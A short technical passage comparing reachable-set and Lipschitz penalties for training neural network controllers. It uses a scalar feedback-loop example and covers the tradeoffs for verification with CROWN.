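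A penalty on the reachable set can account for the direction of the feedback. In the scalar loop, a verifier that keeps the relation between state and input multiplies the width by |1.105 − 0.105K| per step. Training to reduce this width would raise the gain K towards 10.5, where the set shrinks fastest. A Lipschitz penalty would push K towards zero, leaving the other terms in the loss to keep the system stable. If the verifier drops the relation between state and input, the factor becomes 1.105 + 0.105K, and training to reduce the width also pushes K towards zero. Chaudhury and colleagues apply CROWN to the plant and network together, so their method can benefit from feedback that shrinks the set within each step.

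This advantage requires a plant model, an initial set and a run of the verifier at every training iteration. A controller trained for one initial set may produce wide flowpipes from another. A Lipschitz penalty needs none of these, and the resulting bound holds everywhere, which suits a controller that will serve several tasks. Both penalties only encourage tight sets, so the engineer still has to verify the finished network.
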